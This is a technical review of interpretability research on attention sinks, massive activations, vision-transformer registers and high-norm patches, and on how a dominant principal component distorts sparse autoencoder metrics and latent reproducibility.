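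Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace massive activations to one coordinate of the input to the early feed-forward block. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is coordinate 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 there, while the other tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0. The first token's values in all other coordinates were below 2. To test the coordinate's effect, they fed the block random vectors and moved each vector's largest entry into a chosen coordinate. The output had massive activations when they chose 894, but not when they chose 0 or 1742.

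They also proved what happens as the value x in one input coordinate i grows. The output approaches

y ≈ x² · Σ_j α_j ω_j

where ω_j is column j of W_down, scaled to length one. The coefficient α_j is the product of the gate weight and the up weight that connect coordinate i to intermediate unit j, times the original length of column j. It is zero if the gate weight is negative or zero, because SiLU then blocks the unit. For coordinate 894, a single column accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients, and that column has the shape of a massive activation. The five other models they examined each have such an input coordinate too, though two or three columns dominate the sum and in some models the value has to be strongly negative.

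Mao and colleagues object to the earlier derivation because it assumes that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. They compared first-token vectors before and after SiLU. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B, the model on which Sun and colleagues based their derivation, but only 0.30 in QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model.

The objection is correct for the intermediate vector as a whole, but it weakens the quadratic amplifier account less than it seems to. SiLU blocks units with negative inputs and passes strongly positive ones almost unchanged, so the output still grows with the square of the input, as their own theorem shows. The two accounts still disagree about whether a general direction s or a single coordinate triggers the amplifier, though they would coincide in a model where s lies almost entirely along one coordinate.

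Their intervention on real sentences only partly supports the single-coordinate explanation. They overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token and measured the average attention it received in the next layer. Values of −7.5 or lower cut this attention from 0.89 to about 0.46, but it stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards, including the values near zero that are normal for other tokens. Removing the unusually large value was therefore not enough to weaken the sink; the coordinate had to be strongly negative. Either other coordinates can also trigger the amplifier, or the sink needs much less than a full-sized massive activation.

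The remaining 0.46 overstates how strong the sink still is. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second only to itself and the first, so in a short sentence the first position gets high average attention even without a sink.

### What sinks do for the model

Most theories of their function can be compared with one equation. If a head gives weight a to the sink, its output is

output = a · v_sink + (1 − a) · m

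where v_sink is the sink's value vector and m is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. If v_sink is close to zero, the sink scales down whatever else the head has found. At a = 0.9, only a tenth of it remains. If v_sink is not close to zero, the head also adds a nearly constant vector, much as a bias term would.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) argue in *Quantizable Transformers* that sinks let a head do nothing. In BERT, more than 97% of the outliers they recorded in two late layers were at separator tokens, periods and commas. A head that attended to these tokens gave them nearly all its attention weight, but their value vectors were small, so the head barely changed the residual stream. They found the same pattern on background patches in a vision transformer.

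They also explain why a head needs extreme values to do nothing. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, because that would require an infinite gap between scores. Making one token's weight a millionth of the sink's requires a gap of 13.8. Normalization limits the size of the head's input, so the preceding feed-forward block has to produce a huge value to create a large gap. Training also continually pushes toward a larger gap, because the softmax always passes back some gradient.

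Their remedy provides good evidence for this explanation. They stretched the softmax output slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and clipped it back:

clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1)

With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. In BERT models trained this way, the largest activation was 20 instead of 735, and perplexity was slightly better, at 4.41 instead of 4.49. Stretching only the upper end, which permits weights of exactly one but not zero, left the largest activation at 741. The outliers thus depended on whether a head could give tokens a weight of exactly zero.

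Barbero and colleagues found a clear case of such a switch in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the BOS token otherwise. The BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

They propose a broader reason why a model would want heads to do nothing. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to distinguish. They derived an upper limit on how strongly a small change to token i can affect the final vector of token j:

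‖∂v_j^(L) / ∂v_i^(0)‖ ≤ C^L · Σ_paths (product of the weights along the path)

C bounds how much one layer can amplify a change, and the sum runs over all routes from i to j through the L layers. The weight of each step is the sum of the attention weights of all heads, plus a term for a token that stays in place. If every head moves 80% of its attention to a sink, the weights between ordinary tokens shrink to a fifth of their size, and a route with three steps between tokens becomes 125 times weaker.

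Their experiment in Gemma 7B fits this prediction. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the BOS token. The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, as seen in the Llama 3.1 family, and in models trained on longer texts. When they trained 120-million-parameter models on texts of different lengths, almost no sinks formed at 128 tokens, but many formed at greater lengths.

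The effect of text length is disputed. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models and found similar sink rates, between 42% and 46%, for maximum lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. When they computed the training loss only on positions from 1,024 to 4,096, the rate fell to 13%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words by ignoring distant ones. But they measured sinks on sequences of 64 tokens, and this model was never trained on its predictions at those positions, so the low rate may partly reflect where they measured. The larger model size and longer minimum length could explain why they saw no increase with maximum length.

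*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* describes the first token's keys as biases, and Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters, since the vector they produce is almost the same for every input. These descriptions explain how the model stores a sink, but not how a sink helps the model. The constant key is useful because each query can still depend on the text, so the weight a changes from token to token while the sink stays the same.

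Sun and colleagues scaled each head's output by a multiplier called a gate. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 6% when the gate depended on the current token's vector, but only to 41% when the gate was a fixed number for each head. The sink therefore seems to adjust a head's output for each token rather than act as a constant offset.

### Suppressing sinks without harming the model

Sun and colleagues think the joint appearance of sinks and massive activations is an architectural artifact. They base this view on models they trained from scratch. A head counts as having a sink if it gives, on average, more than 30% of its attention to some token in the first half of the sequence.

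| Change to the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Each coordinate squashed separately instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
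| Gate per head that depends on the token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

The different forms of normalization nearly eliminate massive activations but leave the sinks. Restricting the loss to late positions makes massive activations ten times as large and produces far fewer sinks. These results count against Shi and colleagues, who treat sinks as a consequence of massive activations. In today's pretrained models, massive activations help to create sinks, but a model can learn to make a sink without them.

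These results fit the view that sinks serve a function. The gated model could drop its sinks because it had another way to switch heads off. Heads with 8 dimensions also had few sinks but no other way to switch off, and perplexity rose to 11.3, though heads that small are also less capable in other ways. Heads appear to need some way to switch off, and their use of the first token for this appears to be accidental. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) cites a paper whose title calls sinks "provably necessary in softmax transformers". That claim need not conflict with this interpretation, since a gate changes what the softmax has to do.

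Qiu and colleagues found that training failed when they capped the residual stream at 100, yet one model in the table trained normally without ever exceeding 92. The same explanation can reconcile these results, since that model used a different form of normalization. A model with the standard design needs the large activations that a cap removes, but a new design can make them unnecessary.

The evidence that suppression is harmless is also limited to perplexity measurements on models trained on 100 billion tokens. At 200 billion tokens, the unmodified model had sinks in 63% of its heads, and its largest activation had halved to 1,848. The balance between sinks and large activations was evidently still changing when the comparison ended.

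The effect of suppressing the sink in a finished model is more relevant to interpretability. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a BOS token at the start of every text. When they removed the token, the sink rate fell from 91% to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model they trained without a fixed BOS token used whatever word came first as its sink and had a loss of 2.70. A model can therefore form a sink without a BOS token, but one that has learned to rely on that token can't switch to another when it is missing. Much of the rise in loss may come from this mismatch with training rather than from excessive mixing.

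Shi and colleagues instead masked the first token's input to attention in every layer after the massive activation appears. Masking the 10% of coordinates with the largest RMSNorm weights raised Qwen3-4B's average on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9. Masking all the coordinates reduced the average to 37.9, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54% to 28%. The damage depended on the task. A version of the model fine-tuned for mathematics scored 20.9% on grade-school word problems with the full mask and 20.3% without it.

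Fine-tuning with the full mask in place brought the average back to 62.2, but other scores got worse. Word-problem accuracy was 14.6%, and the score on a benchmark of unsafe requests, where lower is better, rose from 3.2 to 10.5. A model can therefore recover most of its general ability without the sink and still do worse in ways the average doesn't show.

### What leaving out the sink hides

An attention plot that omits the sink doesn't show whether a head is active. Suppose a head gives 90% of its weight to the first token, 8% to a name earlier in the sentence and 2% to everything else. If an analyst drops the first token's column and rescales the rest, the head appears to give 80% of its attention to the name. The full plot shows that the head is mostly inactive. Analysts can avoid this error by reporting the sink's weight next to the plot.

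If researchers leave the first token out of SAE training, the dictionary isn't trained on the sink vector. This does little harm if they use the dictionary only to describe what happens at other tokens. But if they replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, they need to keep the original vector at the first position, because a poor reconstruction there could disable attention heads throughout the text. Leaving out the first token also doesn't remove massive activations at periods and line breaks.

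Cancedda's experiments show that the logit lens, a common interpretability tool, can easily miss the sink's contribution. The logit lens interprets an intermediate vector by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which converts the model's final vector into a score for every vocabulary item. Some directions in the residual stream barely affect these scores, so the logit lens barely detects them. Cancedda used the matrix's singular value decomposition to rank the directions by their effect and called the weakest 5% "dark" (256 of 5,120 directions in Llama 2 13B).

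Cancedda expected the dark directions to carry long-range information about a text without disturbing the prediction of the next word, but they might have held only leftovers that the model had moved out of the way. To test this, Cancedda removed the directions from the output of one feed-forward block at a time and measured the loss on 405 short texts. Removing them from the fourth layer's block, which writes the massive activation, badly damaged the predictions, so the directions held more than leftovers.

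To find out what the dark directions carried, Cancedda next swapped the dark part of each token's vector with the dark part from the same position in another text, instead of deleting it. This scrambles any information about the particular text but leaves the BOS token's vector unchanged, because that vector is the same in every text. The sharp increase in loss disappeared. It returned when Cancedda removed the dark directions from the BOS token alone. The dark directions thus mainly serve the attention sink, and Cancedda did not find the expected long-range information.

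The exchange is a form of resample ablation, and the deletion is a form of zero ablation. Either one alone would have been misleading, because deletion suggested that the dark directions matter at every token, and the exchange would have suggested that they don't matter at all.

Cancedda then kept the darkest 5% of directions and removed a quarter of the others after the thirteenth layer. The loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. But when a filter disturbed the sink in the early layers, the model often repeated itself, in one case writing "1969" over and over. One would expect this repetition if heads that can no longer switch off keep copying earlier tokens.

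These results come from Llama 2 base models, and the details vary even within that family. But they show that a direction with almost no direct effect on the output vocabulary can be essential, because it determines where later heads attend.

Leaving out the first token can also make other signals visible. When Cancedda removed it from a plot of attention, bright columns appeared at a few later tokens, which many of the following tokens attended to. Cancedda then searched for tokens that received steady, high attention and found 12,236 cases among about 405,000 combinations of token and layer. From about the fourteenth layer on, these tokens' vectors had an unusually large dark part, as a sink's would. But their cosine similarity to the BOS token's vector was close to zero, whereas the massive-activation tokens that Sun and colleagues studied in Llama 2 7B are nearly identical to one another.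 These tokens may be a separate kind of sink or serve another purpose, and Cancedda's experiments could not settle which.

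## High-norm patches in vision transformers

In language models, the attention sink usually forms at the first token, which carries little content. Many vision transformers instead form their high-norm vectors at some image patches and lose information about those patches. Researchers first treated these vectors as a defect in the model's maps, but later found that deleting them harms the model.

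A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and keeps one token for each, plus a class token whose final vector summarizes the whole image. To see which parts of an image matter, researchers often map how much attention the class token gives each patch, or the norm (length) of each patch's vector. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that a few background patches dominated both kinds of map. They noticed the problem because LOST, a method that finds objects in images without labels, worked well with the model DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2.

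### What the patches contain

In the largest DINOv2, most patch vectors had a norm below 100, and a small, separate group had much larger norms. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of patches exceeded it. These patches emerged around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had such patches, and DINO had none. OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, had them in a smaller size too.

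The high-norm patches closely resembled their four neighbours, as patches of clear sky do, so the model could discard their content and lose little information. The team trained linear probes on single tokens from the largest DINOv2 model to find out what the patches' vectors held instead.

| What the probe predicts | Normal patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | |
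| The patch's pixels (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | |
| Object in the image, ImageNet (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft type (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car model (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A single high-norm patch, usually from the background, reveals the model of a car in an image almost as well as the class token does. "Vision Transformers Need Registers" concludes that large, well-trained models reuse redundant patches to store and process information about the whole image.

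### Registers learned in training

Darcet and colleagues thought the only problem with this computation was its location. They added a few empty tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded their outputs at the end. The model learns the registers' starting vectors in training and uses the same ones for every image. Four registers increased compute by less than 2%, and the high-norm patches disappeared from DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III.

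The new register tokens took over the role of the high-norm patches. On the aircraft task, a high-norm patch gave 73.3% accuracy in a model without registers, and the register gave 71.1% in a model with one. Normal patches gave about 15% in both models.

With registers, DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. On one dataset, the share of images in which LOST correctly located an object rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP. For OpenCLIP, the team ran LOST on the attention layer's value vectors, which barely showed the outliers even without registers. Registers have since become a standard component. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design, includes four by default.

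### Moving the signal without retraining

Retraining a large model to add registers is expensive. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add one to a finished model. In a base-size OpenCLIP model, the norms jumped after the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the affected patches. Their method finds such "register neurons" and redirects their output:

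1. Run many images through the model and mark every patch whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 in OpenCLIP, 150 in DINOv2).
2. Average each feed-forward neuron's activation over the marked patches, considering only layers up to about where the high norms appear. Keep the neurons with the highest averages: 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in the large DINOv2.
3. Append one extra token to the input, with all its values set to zero.
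4. During each run, find each register neuron's highest activation at any token, copy it to the extra token, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

The high norm then forms at the extra token, and the norms of the image patches stay normal. Randomly chosen neurons did not have this effect, even when given the register neurons' activations.

The same technique can give any chosen patch a high norm. Jiang and colleagues used it against attacks that make the image model CLIP misclassify an object by writing a misleading word on it. Moving the high norms onto the patches with the writing cut the attacks' success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%. This supports the finding that a patch loses its local content when its norm becomes extreme.

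For the large DINOv2, the extra token worked about as well as trained registers:

| Measure | No registers | Trained registers | Register added at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Segmentation score (higher is better) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth estimation error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Images with an object correctly located | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |

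OpenCLIP provides the clearest comparison between moving the signal and deleting it. Both interventions remove the high norms from the image patches, but only moving the signal preserves the computation. The model classified 71.3% of ImageNet images correctly both before and after the register neurons' output was moved to the extra token, but accuracy fell to 55.6% when the same neurons were set to zero at every token.

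In a further experiment, the team zeroed the neurons again but gave each attention head one fixed key and value to attend to, averaged from the extra token over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%. On this task, the heads needed somewhere to direct their attention but no information about the particular image, much like heads that use a sink in a language model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had already interpreted registers this way, as learned biases in the attention layers.

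This interpretation could be right even though probing recovered a great deal of information about the image from high-norm patches. A probe can show that a vector contains information, but not that the model uses it.

### Which claims hold in other models

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) tested five claims from the 2023 paper on a wider range of models, including Swin and PVT, which process images in a hierarchy of resolutions. All five claims held for the largest DINOv2 model, but only some held for the other models.

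| Claim | Result in other models |
|---|---|
| Artifacts in the maps are high-norm tokens | Not in general: in the large DINOv2, some patches attract heavy attention without a high norm |
| Large models develop high-norm tokens | Yes, but so do small ones, including DeiT-III Small and OpenCLIP Base |
| High-norm tokens appear where a patch resembles its neighbours | Yes in DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, only weakly in Swin, no in PVT |
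| They hold little local and much global information | Mostly in DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, no in Swin and PVT |
| Registers remove the artifacts without harming performance | Tested only on DINOv2, where accuracy rose slightly in all four sizes |

The fourth claim is weaker than the table suggests. In OpenCLIP Base, high-norm patches predicted the image's class better than normal ones (69.5% against 59.2%). But they also predicted their own position slightly more often (8.2% against 6.8%), although the wrong predictions were further off. Baxevanakis and colleagues still count this model as support for the claim.

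The pattern was reversed in PVT, where high-norm tokens predicted their position with 100% accuracy but predicted the image's class less accurately than normal tokens did (63.5% against 69.3%). The team attributes the perfect score to PVT's convolutions, which preserve spatial information. A simpler possibility is that PVT's high-norm tokens nearly always sit in the same place, so a probe could predict their position without finding detailed spatial information in the vectors. The team defined high-norm tokens as the 2% with the largest norms in each model, and PVT's final grid has only 49 tokens, so on average about one per image qualifies.

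The 2% rule is also unreliable in models without a separate high-norm group. In the small DINOv2, whose maps look clean, it selects the ordinary patches with the highest norms, so the selected patches and the rest predicted the image's class almost equally well in the probe tests.

### Dictionaries for registers and high-norm patches

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained four sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on tokens from layer 8 of the small DINOv2, using versions with and without registers. One SAE covered only registers, one covered only the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms, and the other two each covered all tokens from one version of the model. The SAE for all tokens of the register version explained the most variance, 80.9%. The two specialized SAEs reconstructed their tokens less accurately, with a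 cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals.

The team interpreted each latent by having a vision-language model describe the nine image patches that activated it most. Register latents fell into high-level categories of objects and scenes. Latents from high-norm patches mostly matched backgrounds and textures, so the team proposed that these patches serve as a "texture sink". A comparison with concepts from CLIP gave similar labels.

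The evidence for a texture sink is weak, because the descriptions are of the pixels at the token's location. High-norm patches tend to lie on uniform background, so the labels would be about texture even if the vectors encoded something else. The dictionary also probably describes ordinary patches, because the model used was the small DINOv2, in which neither earlier study found a separate high-norm group.

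Varma and colleagues also set the five most active latents to zero, decoded the rest and measured how far the model's representation of the image changed. The representation's cosine similarity to the original fell by 48.17% for registers but only 0.31% for high-norm patches. They conclude that register latents matter about 150 times as much as high-norm patch latents.

The team's own control undermines that conclusion. Zeroing the five least active register latents caused almost the same drop, 47.05%, so the damage hardly depends on which latents they remove. Much of it may come from replacing the registers with decoded vectors, which omit whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Running the model on the reconstruction with no latents removed would measure this effect. The team itself suggests that the drop reflects a general failure of the registers rather than the loss of particular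 concepts.

A larger dictionary leads to a different description of the registers. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained 32,000 latents on all tokens of the base-size DINOv2 with registers. Hundreds of latents were active only on registers, and one only on the class token. The register latents responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style, rather than to kinds of object. The two accounts may be compatible, because Fel and colleagues counted only latents exclusive to registers. Their count would exclude a latent for dogs that was active on both registers and patches, but a dictionary trained on registers alone could still contain one.

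### Whether the content of a register matters

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, tested the same small DINOv2 with better controls. After every block, they replaced the registers with zeros, their average over many images, random noise with the same mean and variance, or registers from other images. They ran the same test on DINOv3, a newer model in the series.

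| Replacement for the registers | Classification accuracy, DINOv2 | Classification accuracy, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Average | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Matched noise | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers of other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

Results for segmentation and for matching parts between images followed the same pattern. By contrast, replacing the class token with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the test can detect when a token's content matters. Large drops under zero ablation therefore show that these models need plausible vectors in the register positions, not that they need the information in those vectors.

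Varma and colleagues report that replacing two of the four registers with a mean lowered the similarity of the model's representation by about 0.5. When Parodi and colleagues replaced all four with means, the patch vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals. The difference remains unexplained, but the two teams may have averaged over different things.

The registers' content does matter for uses other than classification. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained networks to rebuild images from DINOv2's final vectors. Such networks normally receive only the patches, and adding the four registers improved the standard measure of image quality by 9.5%, and by 5.2% for DINOv3. When the team kept an image's patches but swapped in registers from a recoloured copy, the rebuilt image's average colour shifted towards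 that of the copy. Discarding the registers after the last layer therefore loses usable colour information, even though classification is unaffected.

The result may also depend on model size, and Parodi and colleagues tested only small and base-size models. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) restricted the class token's attention in DINOv2's final layer to either the patches or the registers. The output from the patches alone closely matched the normal output in the small and base-size models, but in the giant model the output from the registers alone was closer. Replacing the registers with an average could therefore substantially degrade the giant model's output, but neither team tested this.

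Lappe and Giese also explain why registers can seem to hold no information about the image. In the giant model, the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images. As in language models, a few outlier dimensions produced nearly all of that similarity. Normalization shrinks these dimensions before the attention layer uses the values that differ between images.

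### What a clean map can hide

When the registers carry most of the information about the whole image, a map of attention to the patches omits the main source of the model's output. For one image, Lappe and Giese compared what the giant model's class token gathered from the patches in the final layer with everything it gathered in that layer. The cosine similarity was −0.009, so the clean map showed almost nothing about how the output arose. The gap was smaller for some other images. It helps to report the registers' share of the attention next to the map, as with the first token in a language model.

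Even with registers, the patch most similar to the class token often lies outside the image's main object. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured how often this patch lay inside the box around the object. In a vision transformer trained on labels, it did so in 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them. In OpenCLIP, adding registers lowered the share from 39.8% to 37.6%. A convolutional network trained on labels reached 68.4%.

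DINO, which has no high-norm patches, scored only 45.3%, so high norms can't be the sole cause. Shi, Yu and Yang argue that high norms are a late symptom of a broader problem, which is that training on whole-image labels lets information about the object spread into the background from the start. When they hid the half of the patches whose vectors were most similar to the class token, the model's summary of the image, classification accuracy did not fall.

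## When one direction dominates the measurements

The extreme vectors at sink tokens all point in nearly the same direction, so that direction can account for most of the variance in a layer's activations. Delisle and Tan measured this direction as the first principal component (PC1) in the middle layers of ten language models, and its share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. PC1 is a real signal that the models depend on, but it distorts the two standard ways of judging a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which are how much variance the SAE explains and how much damage removing each latent does.

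### What PC1 carries

To test whether the models use PC1, Delisle and Tan replaced its value at every token with the average over all tokens. The loss of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.58 to 8.44, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61. In Llama, replacing the value with the average for the same token position did not raise the loss. That model needs a large value at the first token, but not the small differences between texts. In Qwen, the position average still raised the loss to 4.44, probably because extreme values also occur at later tokens, whose positions vary from text to text.

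PC1 contains little information about individual tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, its value correlates almost perfectly with the length of the activation vector. A linear predictor using only PC1 explained about 1% of the variation in how strongly later tokens attend to the first token, while one using everything except PC1 explained 85%.

The share of variance in PC1 depends on the length of the texts as well as the model. Delisle and Tan mostly used passages of at most 128 tokens, in which the first token is a larger fraction of the data than in long passages. When they evaluated a published Pythia-160M dictionary, PC1 held 88% of the variance on chunks of 128 tokens and 33% on chunks of 2,049 tokens. The figures of 70% to 99.9% therefore describe short texts, and the distortion may be milder in long ones.

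### How a good score hides a large error

The reconstruction error x − x̂ has one part along PC1 and one part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is then a weighted average:

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

FVU_content is the same score computed only on what lies outside PC1. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, and in these experiments the error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total. Dropping the first term gives

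FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1/(1 − w₁)

For w₁ = 0.97, the ratio is 1/0.03, or about 33. A dictionary with a reported error of 0.4% then misses about 13% of everything outside PC1. The measured ratios matched the formula to within 0.2%.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Reported error (FVU) | Error outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
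| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The reported score also ranks the dictionaries in the wrong order. The Qwen dictionary has the lowest reported error of the six but the highest error outside PC1. The Gemma-2-9B dictionary has the highest reported error, but its error outside PC1 is lower than that of three others.

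The dictionaries learn a lot outside PC1. Delisle and Tan compared them with a simpler method that describes each token by its 64 largest principal components after PC1. In GPT-2, that method left 36% of the content variance unexplained, while an SAE that also used 64 numbers per token left 14%.

### Why the most important latents fail to recur

If a latent captures something that belongs to the model, it should reappear when researchers retrain the sparse autoencoder (SAE) from a different seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two SAEs trained on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least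 0.7 with those of the same partner.

Only 42% of the latents passed, and only 30% did in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary appeared in none of the others. Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but many unshared ones also had a clear meaning, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An unmatched latent is therefore not necessarily noise, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the model's features.

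One would still expect the most important latents to recur most reliably. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern across many models and SAE types in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Stable latents carried most of the signal relevant to reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little individual effect. But the unstable latents clustered in subspaces that did recur, which suggests that SAEs from different runs often represent the same region of activation space with different directions.

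Delisle and Tan found the opposite at the top of the ranking. They ranked latents by zero ablation and counted a latent as recurring if any decoder direction in another run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models gave similar results. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is weaker, about 90% of the top 50 recurred.

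The two findings are compatible because the reversal affects few latents. Across the whole dictionary, importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated (0.11 to 0.19). Among GPT-2's top 300 latents, 60% recurred, compared with 47% across the whole dictionary. But researchers who trace circuits or look for spurious features usually start at the top of the ranking.

The top latents differ between runs because a TopK SAE has no reason to prefer one way of rebuilding PC1 over another. Suppose the activation at the first token is 1,000v, where v is the PC1 direction, and let u be any direction perpendicular to v. One run might learn these two latents:

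d₁ = 0.5v + 0.866u

d₂ = 0.5v − 0.866u

If both latents have the value 1,000, the u parts cancel and the sum is 1,000v. Another run might use a different perpendicular direction in place of u and reconstruct the activation just as well. The cosine similarity between the two runs' latents is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, far too low for a match. A single latent along v could also reconstruct the activation. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so within that limit all of these solutions have the same loss.

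The example also shows why such latents look important. Setting d₁ to zero leaves 500v − 866u, so the reconstruction contains a large u component that was never in the activation. Setting both to zero removes that component. Li and Janson would use the term "spoofing" for much of the damage from removing one latent, because later layers receive false information. To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that was perpendicular to PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This caused 88% to 100% of the original damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

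They call the latents that jointly rebuild PC1 "tiles" and identify them by their alignment with PC1, the squared cosine between a latent's direction and PC1. Latents with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the normal rate, those with intermediate alignment recurred at most 2.6% of the time, and the few above 0.6 recurred in every run. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active latents.

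The proof that infinitely many solutions exist covers only activations that consist entirely of PC1. In a real dictionary, the tiles also have to fit the other latents. When Delisle and Tan reset a group of PC1-aligned latents and retrained only that group, none of 40 attempts came within 1% of the original's error after equally long training. So the tiles in a finished dictionary are not freely interchangeable, even though separate training runs produce different ones.

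### What a magnitude penalty changes

In the example above, the two partially aligned latents have a total activation of 2,000, while a single latent along v needs only 1,000. A penalty on the sum of activations should therefore favour the aligned solution, which is the same in every run. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs. The share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, and the number of active latents and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

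The comparison between SAE types supports the same conclusion. With the original L1 penalty, 95% to 100% of the top 50 recurred in each of the eight models tested. With TopK, 6% to 56% recurred in the six models where PC1 accounted for at least 93% of the variance. Paulo and Belrose had also found L1-trained SAEs more stable than TopK ones.

With the penalty, the tiles remained instead of being replaced by one aligned latent. The number of latents with intermediate alignment grew from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but most of them now recurred. The penalty apparently makes one arrangement of many latents preferable to the others, which the example with two latents doesn't capture.

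The penalty also needs careful tuning. In Pythia-1.4B, a penalty about a hundred times stronger than necessary left only eight latents active per token and more than doubled the error outside PC1. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs that also limited the gradient's size at each training step, the penalty that had previously worked well left only 53 latents in use.

A more direct approach was to start training with one latent already pointing along PC1. The typical number of tiles in GPT-2 fell from 65 to one, and 68% of the top 50 latents recurred. But the error outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

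### Two ways to take PC1 out of the analysis

The main remedy that Delisle and Tan propose, which they call bypass, keeps PC1 in the language model and removes it only from the dictionary's task:

1. Compute the average activation and the PC1 direction from the training data.
2. Subtract the average and the PC1 component from every activation.
3. Train the SAE on what is left.
4. Add the average and the token's original PC1 component back before passing the reconstruction to the language model.

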